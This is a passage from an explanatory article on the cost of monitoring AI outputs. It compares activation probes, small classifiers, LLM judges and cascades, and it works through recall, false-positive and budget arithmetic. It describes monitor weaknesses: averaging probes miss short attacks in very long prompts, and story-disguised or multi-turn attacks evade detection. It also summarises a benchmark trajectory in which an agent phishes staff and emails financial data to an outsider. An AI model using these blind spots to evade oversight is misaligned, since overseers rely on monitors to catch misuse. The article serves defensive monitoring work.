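# How the cost of monitoring decides whether every AI output is checked or only a sample

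## What it costs to check an AI output

AI monitoring means examining what an AI system reads, does and produces to tell whether someone is misusing it or it has gone wrong. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a monitor that detects worrying behaviour can set off an automatic safeguard or call in a person before harm follows.

Much of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers look for users who try to get help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, often with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's safety training. They also look for cases where a model may have done something nobody wanted, which is a bigger worry now that many models work as agents and carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account.

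Checking an output uses computing power and time, and it frustrates some harmless users. Some kinds of monitor cost thousands of times more to run than others. Developers therefore have to choose which outputs to check and how well to check each one.

### What a monitor reads

A monitor is any system that reads an AI's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity and scores them for harm. The least it can read is the user's prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a study from Google's AI laboratory, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) looked only at prompts when they built monitors for cyberattacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also kept to prompts in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, partly because inputs make up the vast majority of the tokens (words and pieces of words) that a model processes.

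A prompt or a reply can mislead when read alone, so a monitor can read both together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a user who asks about hydrochloric acid in a riddle that gives the ingredients poetic names. The model answers using the same names. Someone who saw only the answer would find a few odd sentences about winter and the sea, and could miss that they were about hydrochloric acid.

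An agent leaves a longer record, called its trajectory, which contains every message and tool use. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) assembled about 6,200 trajectories in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. In one that runs to 72 messages, the user asks for a series of small jobs, some of them ordinary, and the agent drafts and sends an email to a company's staff, collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and near the end emails financial data to an outsider. A monitor needs most of the record to detect the whole scheme. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are now commonly used to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

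### The kinds of monitor, from cheapest to dearest

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. An activation probe is a small classifier that computes a harm score from these activations. The simplest probes compute only a single weighted sum.

The small classifier is next in cost. It is a separate, fairly small language model that developers train on examples of harmful and harmless text. Probes and small classifiers are the usual cheap monitors. Each check costs a small fraction of what it costs to produce the output.

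A prompted language model can check outputs without special training. Kramár and colleagues added the text to be checked to a fixed set of instructions, gave both to one of Google's Gemini models and used its answer as the verdict. A capable model that reads the full output is a strong judge, but running it can cost a sizeable share of what it cost to produce the output.

A reasoning model costs even more, because it writes out its reasoning before it decides. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes one that reads a written policy along with the content to be judged and works out how the policy applies. Staff can therefore change the policy without retraining the model. But the extra expense doesn't always make the verdicts better. OpenAI has seen ordinary classifiers outperform this model when trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples.

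The most expensive checks are done by agents that investigate a case and, above them, by people. OpenAI uses the whole range of checks on its own internal traffic. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them from cheapest to most expensive as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

### Why a probe is nearly free

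The cost of running a language model depends mostly on how many tokens it handles and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it has. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use this rule to calculate that Google's small model Gemma 3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations for every token it reads.

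They compare this with a probe on the larger Gemma 3 27B, which by their count has 46 layers, each yielding 4,096 numbers per token. A probe that reads all of them does one multiplication and one addition for each number, so it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. The small classifier needs about 21,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues found a gap of the same order, with probes more than 10,000 times cheaper than the language models they matched in accuracy.

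The probe needs little compute because it reuses activations that the monitored model already had to compute in order to reply. A separate model has to start from the text and pass every token through all of its own layers. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) gives formulas for the compute each needs. For a text of L tokens and a model with H activations per token at the layer in question, a probe that averages over the text needs about LH + 2H operations. A text monitor with P parameters needs 2PL. Both grow with the length of the text, but H is in the thousands and P in the billions.

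Even a large number of probes slows a system only slightly. *GateWatch* (2026) tested probes that are tiny classifiers, each using a handful of features drawn from the activations of the model Gemma-2-9B. With 1,000 of them running at once, the system kept 97–98% of its normal speed.

Probes save much less when the activations they need aren't already available. In some of its experiments, *When Do Model Internals Help?* ran conversations from small models through a 32-billion-parameter model only so that probes could read the larger model's activations. That full extra pass eliminated most of the saving. A company that rents a model over the internet without access to its activations would have the same problem.

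### Overhead, and the costs that are not computation

Overhead is the cost of monitoring as a percentage of the cost of running the monitored model. If a separate monitor reads each token once, the rule of thumb puts overhead at roughly the monitor's parameter count divided by the monitored model's, because the token count cancels. A monitor with 4 billion parameters adds about 15% to the cost of running a model with 27 billion. A monitor as large as the monitored model adds 100%, which is why Kramár and colleagues warn that monitoring everything with a comparably capable model could double the total cost.

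For one family of models, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put a probe at 0.1% of the monitored model's computation, and four separate classifiers of increasing size at 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25%. They put a hybrid at 4.25%. It reuses the monitored model's work up to its last layer and retrains only that layer to recognise harm. The figures for the probe and the hybrid are illustrative, because the true ones would reveal commercial secrets about the model's design. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computation in some recent launches.

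Percentages in this field can be misleading because papers use different baselines. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets an older classifier system at 100% in its main comparison and measures newer ones against it, so those figures are not overheads on the model itself.

Checking an output can also delay it. A probe can score a reply while the model is still writing it. A separate classifier that reads the reply needs at least one pass of its own after the text appears, and a reasoning model takes even longer. Where the delay would annoy users, OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning monitor in the background and steps in later if the monitor finds something unsafe.

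Monitors also block harmless requests. Anthropic's first classifier system refused 0.38% of production traffic, and presumably almost all of those requests came from people who meant no harm. The system also added 23% overhead, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say that the refusals and the overhead together limited how widely it could be deployed.

Human time is the tightest limit on checking, because a developer can rent more computers within the hour but cannot hire and train reviewers that fast. Pramod and colleagues argue that, in practice, the number of cases people can review determines how readily a monitor is set to flag outputs. They cite an earlier experiment in which expensive human review could cover only 2% of trajectories.

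### Why an agent costs more to judge than a chat

A monitor can check a chat reply by reading it once, but an agent keeps adding messages, so a monitor meant to stop it partway has to judge it repeatedly. If each judgment takes the history into account, the monitor may have to reread that history every time.

Suppose a trajectory has N messages of equal length. A monitor that looks at each message separately reads N messages in total. A monitor that rereads the trajectory so far with each new message reads 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2. The ordinary trajectories in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues average about 30 messages. For a 30-message trajectory, the first monitor reads 30 messages and the second reads 465. For the 72-message theft of financial data, they read 72 and 2,628.

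That is the bad case, and a developer can reduce the monitor's work by asking for a verdict only after the agent's own messages, or by storing the monitor's work on earlier text so that it doesn't have to repeat it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rely on such storage to follow a reply as it grows. If a late verdict is good enough, the monitor can read the trajectory once, at the end.

Pramod and colleagues calculate the cost of a check from the tokens the monitor reads and the tokens it writes, each charged at its own rate. These rates are roughly ten times higher for expensive models than for cheap ones. A monitor that reasons in writing before it gives a score writes ten to a hundred times as many tokens as one that does not. For several of their monitors, they also averaged five scores at each step, so they paid for the written tokens five times.

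### Why most flags are false

Harm is rare in ordinary traffic, which causes a problem for even a good monitor. Suppose a monitor reads all of the million exchanges a service handles, and 100 of them are harmful. These numbers are invented but plausible.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

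Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are harmful, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the monitor flags, here 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, here 1%. Coverage is the share of all outputs that at least one monitor reads, here 100%. If the same monitor read only a random tenth of the outputs, it would catch, on average, 9 of the 100 harmful ones.

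If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will produce 10,089 flags, of which only 90, or one in 112, are correct. Reviewing every flag at five minutes each would take about 840 hours.

Lowering the false positive rate helps much more than improving recall. A monitor that missed nothing would add only ten true flags to the ten thousand false ones. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 1,000 false flags, and one flag in twelve would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, roughly the prevalence multiplied by the recall.

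Test results can hide this problem because benchmarks contain a high proportion of harmful cases. One part of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues has 582 harmful trajectories and 583 harmless ones. The imaginary monitor would raise about 524 true flags and 6 false ones there, so 99% of its flags would be right, compared with under 1% in the table above. Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed false positive rate because neither number depends on the proportion of harmful cases in the test.

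The effect of a false flag depends on what the service does next. If it refuses the request, a harmless user gets no answer. If a person has to review the flag, that takes minutes of paid time. A second, better monitor might resolve it for a fraction of what the reply itself cost.

### Four ways to spend the budget

A developer can run a cheap monitor on every output and act on its flags alone. It can pay for a strong judge to read every output in full. It can give the strong judge a random sample of outputs, chosen regardless of any other monitor's results. Or it can run the cheap monitor on every output and send only the outputs it flags to the strong judge.

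## How many harmful outputs the same budget catches under each allocation

A developer can estimate how much each of the four allocations will cost and how many harmful outputs it will catch before running any of them. To do this, the developer needs to know the prevalence of harmful outputs and each monitor's recall, false positive rate and cost per check.

### The formulas

Suppose a service produces N outputs and a share p of them are harmful. The strong judge costs S per check, with recall R and false positive rate F. The cheap monitor costs c per check, with recall r and false positive rate f. These are the averages to expect over many batches of traffic:

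| Allocation | Cost | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor on everything | Nc | Npr | N(1 − p)f |
| Strong judge on everything | NS | NpR | N(1 − p)F |
| Strong judge on a random share s | sNS | sNpR | sN(1 − p)F |
| Cascade: strong judge on what the cheap monitor flags | N(c + eS) | NprR | N(1 − p)fF |

The e in the last row is the share of outputs that the cheap monitor escalates to the judge. It equals pr + (1 − p)f, where the first term is the share of outputs that are harmful and flagged, and the second is the share that are harmless and flagged. When harm is rare, nearly everything the monitor escalates is harmless, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues leave out the first term when they calculate the cost of a two-stage classifier.

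A cascade catches a harmful output only if both monitors flag it, so its recall is r times R if the two monitors err independently. Adding more stages lowers recall further. OpenAI's internal system has four automated layers, and four independent stages in a row with 90% recall each would catch only 66% of harmful outputs.

The cost formula matches the figures that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report for Anthropic's classifiers. In one of their systems, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second classifier on all traffic. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that total, as it does in the paper. The researchers later replaced the first classifier with a probe that cost almost nothing and escalated 5.5% of traffic. This reduces the total to 0.055, about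 an eighth of 0.43, which matches the roughly eightfold saving they report.

### A million outputs, 100 of them harmful

The following illustrative example uses the same traffic as the earlier table of flags, a million outputs of which 100 are harmful, but now there are two monitors. One unit of cost is the price of one check by the strong judge.

- The strong judge costs 1 unit per check, catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.
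- The cheap monitor costs 0.01 units per check, catches 60% and wrongly flags 1%.

| Allocation | Cost in units | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Units per catch | Cost if a person reviews every flag at 20 units |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong judge on everything | 1,000,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 11,111 | 1,021,798 |
| Strong judge on a random 2% | 20,000 | 1.8 | 20 | 11,111 | 20,436 |
| Cascade | 20,059 | 54 | 10 | 371 | 21,339 |
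| Cheap monitor alone | 10,000 | 60 | 9,999 | 167 | 211,180 |

In the cascade, the cheap monitor checks every output for 10,000 units and flags 60 harmful outputs and 9,999 harmless ones. The judge checks those 10,059 outputs for 10,059 units, confirms 54 of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms about 10 of the harmless ones. If the two monitors' errors are correlated, the 54 could be anywhere between 50 and 60. The random sample costs almost the same as the cascade and catches a thirtieth as many harmful outputs.

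Random sampling cuts both the bill and the number of catches by a factor of 50, so each catch still costs 11,111 units, and this is true at any sample size. To catch 54 harmful outputs by random sampling, the developer would have to judge 60% of all traffic, at a cost of 600,000 units. A random sample can also be used to measure how much harm there is, a benefit that a count of catches doesn't include.

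The cheap monitor alone has the lowest monitoring cost per catch in the table, at 167 units, but that excludes the cost of separating its 60 catches from 9,999 false flags. If a person does this at 20 units per flag, the review costs 201,180 units, about twenty times as much as the monitoring. With the cascade, a person reviews only 64 flags. The cascade becomes cheaper once human review costs slightly more than one unit per flag, because the judge can then clear the false flags for less than a person can.

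Reviewers who made no mistakes would confirm all 60 of the cheap monitor's true flags, six more than the cascade finds, but each of those six would add about 31,600 units to the cost. With only the cascade's budget of 20,059 units, the developer could pay for the cheap monitor and about 500 human reviews, which would find three harmful outputs on average.

A service that refuses whatever the monitor flags has no review costs. It would refuse 9,999 harmless users with the cheap monitor alone and 10 with the cascade.

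These error rates are similar to those Kramár and colleagues measured for cyberattack prompts. On short, ordinary coding prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% and their chosen probe 0.7%. On short, plainly written attack prompts, each missed 8.6%. When another model had disguised the attacks as part of a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. The example's cheap monitor, with 60% recall, is therefore about as good as the probe was against disguised attacks. But the example's false positive rates are too low for some services. On harmless questions about cybersecurity, the probe wrongly flagged 7% and Flash 14%, so a product for security engineers would generate many more flags than in the example.

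### What one more catch costs

For a developer that already runs the cascade, switching to the strong judge on every output uses 979,941 more units and catches 36 more harmful outputs. That is about 27,000 units for each extra catch, compared with an average of 371 units per catch in the cascade. The table's averages don't show how many units each extra catch takes.

The gap is so large because the cascade has already picked out the outputs where harm is easiest to find. The remaining outputs include 40 harmful ones among nearly 990,000 harmless ones.

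Health economists have argued over a similar gap between marginal and average cost in cancer screening. In one analysis of a programme of six successive stool tests for bowel cancer, the marginal cost of the sixth test was as much as 20,000 times the average cost. Brown and Burrows (1990) disputed this figure in *The sixth stool guaiac test*, calling the resulting bill "$47 Million that never was". Marginal costs of this kind are sensitive to the assumed recall, because a small change in the number of cases left to find greatly changes the cost of finding each one.

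Whether 27,000 units is too much to spend on one extra catch depends on the harm. If one check by the strong judge costs a cent, each extra catch costs about $270. That may be too much to spend catching one more spam email, and very little to spend catching someone getting usable help with a biological weapon.

### When a cheap first check pays for itself

For two monitors that each work alone, catches per unit of cost equal prevalence times recall divided by cost. Prevalence is the same for both, so it drops out of the comparison, and the cheap monitor catches more per unit whenever

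r/c > R/S.

In the example, this measure is 60 for the cheap monitor and 0.9 for the strong judge. The cheap monitor could have a recall below 1% and still match the strong judge's score. The measure overstates the cheap monitor's value because it ignores false flags.

A fairer test compares the cascade with a random sample, since the strong judge confirms every catch in both. The cascade catches prR/(c + eS) per unit and the sample catches pR/S. Dividing both by pR and rearranging shows that the cascade wins when

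r − e > c/S.

When harm is rare, e is almost the same as f. The condition then requires the cheap monitor's recall minus its false positive rate to exceed the ratio of its cost to the judge's. Here the difference is 0.59 and the cost ratio is 0.01.

Raising the strong judge's recall increases the number of harmful outputs caught by the cascade and by the random sample in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which of them catches more.

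The condition also gives the minimum recall that makes the cheap monitor worth using. In the example, the cascade catches more harmful outputs than the random sample if the monitor's recall is above 2%. At 2%, both would catch 1.8 harmful outputs for about 20,000 units. At 1%, which equals its false positive rate, the monitor would be flagging at random, and the 10,000 units spent on it would be wasted.

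These formulas use the same price for every check, which can be badly wrong. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) studies systems that send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. If the expensive model costs 25 times as much per token and gets 2% of the requests, the bill falls by a factor of 16.9 when all requests are the same length. But hard requests are often long, and if that 2% uses 100 times as many tokens per request as the rest, the factor is only 1.46.

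Flagged outputs could be longer than average too, particularly if they come from agents. If they are five times the average length, the cascade in the example uses about 60,300 units, or 1,117 per catch. It would stop outperforming random sampling only if flagged outputs were about 59 times the average length.

Building the cheap monitor also has a cost, because a developer has to collect labelled examples, run them through the model to get activations, and train the probe. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a paper on probes that stop failing agent runs early, calculates the break-even point by dividing the one-time cost by the net saving per run. In the running example, finding 54 harmful outputs costs 0.6 units per output of traffic with random sampling and 0.02 with the cascade, a saving of 0.58. If the cheap monitor cost a million units to build, it would break even after about 1.7 million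 outputs. A large service might produce that many in a day, while a small company with a specialised product might never reach that number.

### Which outputs to judge first

When the budget is too small to judge every output, the judge should start with the outputs most likely to be harmful. These can be ranked by likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the cheap monitor's result if the output is harmful, divided by the probability of that result if the output is harmless.

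In the example, the ratio is 0.6/0.01 = 60 for a flag and 0.4/0.99, or about 0.4, for no flag. Multiplying the original odds of harm by the ratio gives the new odds. The odds that an output is harmful are 1 to 9,999 before any check and 60 to 9,999 after a flag, so one flagged output in 168 is harmful. Among the outputs without a flag, about one in 25,000 is harmful. Since the judge misses a tenth of the harmful outputs it reads, it needs about 186 checks per catch among the flagged outputs and about 27,500 among the rest.

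Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general rule, known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). Of all tests with the same false positive rate, the one with the highest recall flags everything whose likelihood ratio is above some cutoff.

In *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in economic terms why outputs should be flagged according to a ratio. Suppose a narrow type of output makes up a share h of all harmful traffic and a share g of all harmless traffic. Flagging that type adds h to recall and g to the false positive rate. If each unit of false positive rate offsets t units of recall, the type is worth flagging when h is greater than t times g, or equivalently when h/g is greater than t. Any other rule flags some type with a low ratio while passing over one with a higher ratio,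 and swapping them would raise recall without raising the false positive rate.

The lemma assumes a limit on false positives, while a developer has a limit on the number of checks. When harm is rare, the two limits are nearly the same, because almost every checked output is harmless. Ranking outputs by likelihood ratio also ranks them by their probability of being harmful, so a judge that works down the list finds as many harmful outputs as possible for a given number of checks. If some outputs cost more to judge than others, the developer should rank them by the probability of harm divided by the cost of the check.

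A developer sets the cutoff by deciding how much a false flag matters. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes, they weighted the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the share of attacks missed. For a probe that ranked prompts perfectly, that weighting would flag any prompt with a likelihood ratio above 10. At the example's prevalence, a prompt at that cutoff would have about a one in a thousand chance of being harmful, which is high enough to justify sending it to a second monitor but too low to justify refusing the customer.

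All this depends on the cheap monitor's scores differing between harmful and harmless outputs. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example of a score that is accurate on average but useless for routing. A cheap model answers 90% of requests correctly, an expensive one answers 99% correctly, and a router predicts a 90% chance of success for the cheap model on every request. Because the router can't distinguish the requests that will fail, it has to send a random 89% of traffic to the expensive model to reach 98% accuracy. Even with a 25-fold price difference, this reduces the bill by a factor of only 1.12. A monitor that similarly gave every output the same score would have a likelihood ratio of 1 for each output. A cascade built on it would select outputs for the expensive monitor at random and add the cost of running the cheap one.

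*Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (Hua et al., 2025) uses the lemma to decide which of several monitors to run, and when to intervene, within a fixed average budget.

A budget of 15,000 units can't cover the cascade on all the traffic. If the developer ran the cheap monitor on everything, it could then judge only about half the flags and would catch about 27 harmful outputs. Running the whole cascade on a random three-quarters of the traffic would catch about 40, because none of the budget would go to cheap checks whose flags are never judged. If the cheap monitor gives a graded score, the developer could instead judge only the outputs with the highest scores. How well that works depends on how many of the harmful outputs score near the top.

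### When the ranking changes

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest of the example the same. The last column shows the cost of each additional harmful output caught when a developer switches from the cascade to judging every output.

| Change to the example | Caught by the cascade | Units per catch, cascade | Units per catch, strong judge on all or a random sample | Units per extra catch |
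|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 54 | 371 | 11,111 | 27,200 |
| 10 harmful outputs instead of 100 | 5.4 | 3,705 | 111,111 | 272,000 |
| 10,000 harmful outputs | 5,400 | 5 | 111 | 271 |
| Cheap monitor costs nothing | 54 | 186 | 11,111 | 27,500 |
| Cheap monitor costs a third of the judge | 54 | 6,359 | 11,111 | 18,200 |
| Cheap monitor's recall is 10% | 9 | 2,223 | 11,111 | 12,100 |
| Cheap monitor's recall is 2% | 1.8 | 11,112 | 11,111 | 11,111 |

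The prevalence of harmful outputs changes the cost per catch but hardly affects how the methods rank. When harmful outputs are ten times rarer, each catch costs about ten times as much under either method, and the cascade stays 30 times cheaper. Even when 1% of outputs are harmful, it is 23 times cheaper. But prevalence does affect whether it is worth paying to catch the harmful outputs the cascade misses. At 1%, it misses 4,600, and judging every output would catch 3,600 of them for 271 units each, which starts to look reasonable.

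Harmful outputs are probably rarer in some real traffic than in the example. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or fewer than one per 10,000 trajectories. The company's own testers triggered many of them. The alert count only roughly indicates how common harmful outputs are, because it includes those tests and excludes whatever the monitor missed.

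The cost ratio can change which allocation catches more harmful outputs, but only if the cheap monitor isn't much cheaper than the judge. With the example's error rates, the cascade beats random sampling until the cheap monitor costs 59% as much as the judge. Anthropic's classifier, at one-third of the judge's price, was below that threshold, and probes are far below it. *The Agent Knew* (2026) compares a probe-like readout of an agent's activations with a language model that reasons in writing about each action. The language model needed about a billion times as much computation.

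In the same paper, a strong language-model judge cost 4 to 8 times as much as the agent's own turn, even with the judge's earlier work stored for reuse. For mixture-of-experts agents, which are cheap to run because they use only some of their parameters on each token, the judge cost 41 to 64 times as much. Most businesses could not afford to judge every action at those rates. If a free probe escalated 1% of actions of average length, the judge would add 4–8% to the cost of an ordinary agent, but 41–64% to the cost of a mixture-of-experts agent. A developer facing the higher figure might need a stage between the probe and the judge, or a probe that escalates far fewer actions.

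Cancer screening provides measured results for a case where the cheap check cost about a tenth as much as the strong one. *Cost-Effectiveness of Total Colonoscopy in Screening of Colorectal Cancer in Japan* reports that giving everyone a colonoscopy cost 2,124,000 yen per cancer found, while giving everyone a stool test, followed by a colonoscopy if it was positive, cost 1,629,000 yen. The totals work out to about 15,500 yen per colonoscopy and 1,600 yen per stool test. The stool test flagged 6.1% of people, but only 55% of them went on to have the colonoscopy. If all of them had, the estimated cost per cancer found would have dropped to 1,090,000 yen. The cascade's advantage was therefore a factor of 1.3, or about 2 with full follow-up, compared with 30 in the example. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people.

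The number of catches depends most on the cheap monitor's recall. With a recall of 10%, the cascade's cost per catch is still a fifth of a random sample's, but it finds only 9 of the 100 harmful outputs. A developer that looked only at cost per catch would overlook how many the cascade misses.

Recall also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Pramod and colleagues allow their monitors a false positive rate of up to 10%. If the example's cheap monitor could reach 90% recall at that rate, the cascade would cost about 110,000 units and catch 81 harmful outputs. That is 27 more than with the stricter threshold, and each extra catch would cost about 3,300 units, compared with 27,200 when the extra catches come from judging every output. Judging every output would then catch only nine more than the cascade, at almost 99,000 units each.

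## The case for a cheap monitor on every output

If a probe adds 0.1% to the cost of running a model, using it on only a random half of the outputs would save 0.05% and miss about half of the problems it would have caught. This is the basic argument for putting a cheap monitor on every output, and several developers have acted on it. Google DeepMind has deployed misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. Anthropic has its model Claude assess each conversation right after it replies. Goodfire, a startup that sells monitors of this kind, is optimistic that developers can monitor every training run for cheating.

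The argument works only if the cheap monitor catches a good share of the harm, and early probes had trouble doing this on long texts.

### How to train a linear probe

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes to recognise attempts to get information about biological weapons. They started with about 70,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, which Claude models wrote from a description of permitted and forbidden content. The researchers then altered the prompts, for example by translating them into other languages, enciphering them or inserting them into known jailbreak templates.

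Training a simple probe on such prompts takes four steps:

1. Run each prompt through the model that needs guarding and record the activations at one layer. This gives a list of numbers, hₜ, for each token t.
2. Average these lists over all T tokens, so that each prompt becomes a single list: h̄ = (1/T) Σ hₜ.
3. Multiply each number in h̄ by its own weight and add up the results, plus a constant: z = w·h̄ + b. The function q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns this score into a probability of harm between 0 and 1.
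4. Adjust the weights w and the constant b to make the total error as small as possible. The error is −log q for a harmful prompt and −log(1 − q) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes cost the most.

The guarded model never changes. The finished probe is one list of weights and a constant. The service uses these to compute a score from the model's activations, then compares the score with a threshold.

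### Why averaging hides a short attack in a long text

Because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums, the probe in effect scores each token separately, as sₜ = w·hₜ + b, and averages the scores.

Suppose each token in a 20-token harmful request scores 9, while ordinary tokens score 1. The mean score is 5 in a 40-token prompt and 1.16 in a 1,000-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues tested prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, most of it computer code with a request placed somewhere in it. At that length the mean would be 1.0002, and no practical threshold could distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

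Cunningham, Peng and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the training method and changing how the probe adds up its scores in use. Their probe keeps a moving average in which the newest token counts for half:

mₜ = ½sₜ + ½mₜ₋₁

The final score is the highest value that the moving average mₜ reaches in the text. In the example, mₜ stays at 1 during ordinary text and then rises to 5, 7, 8 and 8.5 over the first four harmful tokens, however long the prompt is. (The example leaves out a first step that converts each token's score to a number between 0 and 1, which doesn't change the idea.) But a single stray token with a score of 9 also raises mₜ to 5, and a very long text has many chances to contain one.

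Taking the maximum over windows makes the probe less sensitive to a single stray score. The probe averages the scores in every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. If the other nine tokens average 1, a stray 9 raises the window's average only to 1.8, while ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 9 still give 9.

Attention-weighted probes learn which tokens to count. A small neural network first turns each token's activations into a new list yₜ. The probe then uses two learned lists of weights, q and v:

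score = Σ exp(q·yₜ)(v·yₜ) / Σ exp(q·yₜ)

Here v·yₜ is the token's score and exp(q·yₜ) is the weight given to that score. A probe can have several pairs of q and v, known as heads, and add up their results. If each harmful token in the example has a thousand times the weight of an ordinary one, the 1,000-token prompt scores 8.6. The 900,000-token prompt still scores only 1.17, because its ordinary tokens together outweigh the 20 harmful ones, though each has only a thousandth of the weight.

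Kramár and colleagues tried two repairs. One, which they call MultiMax, drops the weighted average and keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head, Σₕ maxₜ(vₕ·yₜ). The other computes the attention-weighted average separately inside each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest window:

score = maxₜ [Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ], with j running over the ten tokens that end at t

where aⱼ is the token's attention weight and vⱼ its score. They chose this second design for their further experiments.

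The results closely match the arithmetic. The last column combines nine tests, weighting a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
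| Attention probe, highest token only | 44.0% | 0.0% | 21.9% |
| Attention probe, ten-token windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.4% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

The plain average missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. Taking the highest-scoring token missed none, but it would have flagged almost half of the harmless prompts. The windowed probe avoided both failures, even though it was trained without any long prompts. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts worked slightly better, but training it was 22 times as expensive because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training chips' memory.

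A probe's design affected its error more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points, and choosing the one with the best validation score typically cut the weighted error by 0.3 percentage points. Switching from the plain-average linear probe to the best design cut it by almost 4 percentage points.

### How close probes come to a language model

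The windowed probe can fairly be described as comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is striking because the paper reports that its probes cost over 10,000 times less than language models. The probe made somewhat more weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and fewer than Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three, but the uncertainty on these figures is wide. The paper's claim that its probes perform better than language models is stronger than these results support.

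The weighted error also doesn't show where each monitor is weak. The probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, while Flash missed 14%. For attacks disguised with publicly known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%, even though the probe's training data contained none of those jailbreaks. A developer worried mainly about people copying jailbreaks off the internet might reasonably prefer the probe even if both monitors were free.

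Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared their probes with separate classifiers of increasing size. Their harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous biology questions under various disguises, some of them new to the probes, and 2,500 prompts that testers had used to get harmful answers from Claude. The researchers averaged each monitor's recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. This makes sense for a service that must keep false flags rare.

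The moving-average probe performed between a classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the guarded model and one that uses 9%. A second type of probe did about as well. The researchers added a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether it contained harmful biological information, and read the activations at the last token. The question encourages the model to gather the relevant information in one place, but processing it raises the probe's compute to about 3% of the guarded model's. The plain-average probe did worse than even the smallest classifier, which uses 0.6%.

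### Retraining only the last layer

A developer who can accept a few percent more computation can use the hybrid mentioned earlier, which shares all but its last layer with the model it monitors. A language model passes text through its layers in order, and most of the information it computes about a text is available before the last one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained a copy of the last layer to complete an added question with the word "harmful" or "not". The original last layer still produces the replies, so the retraining can't damage them.

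This hybrid did slightly better than a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the guarded model, while using an illustrative 4.25% itself. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. On data like its training examples, the hybrid did worse than fully trained classifiers with the same test performance. The researchers think it caught up on the unfamiliar test prompts because it draws on a larger model, which has learned more about language. If they are right, low-compute monitors that draw on the guarded model will improve as that model does.

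Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume for illustration that a probe adds 0.1% to the model's computation, which is probably too high for the simplest probes. By the earlier arithmetic for Gemma 3 27B, a probe that reads every layer adds less than 0.001%. The comparison with small classifiers could slightly favour the probes, since a developer could train those classifiers for longer than the researchers did. The testers had also been attacking other defences and weren't trying to fool the probes.

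### Asking the model about its own conversation

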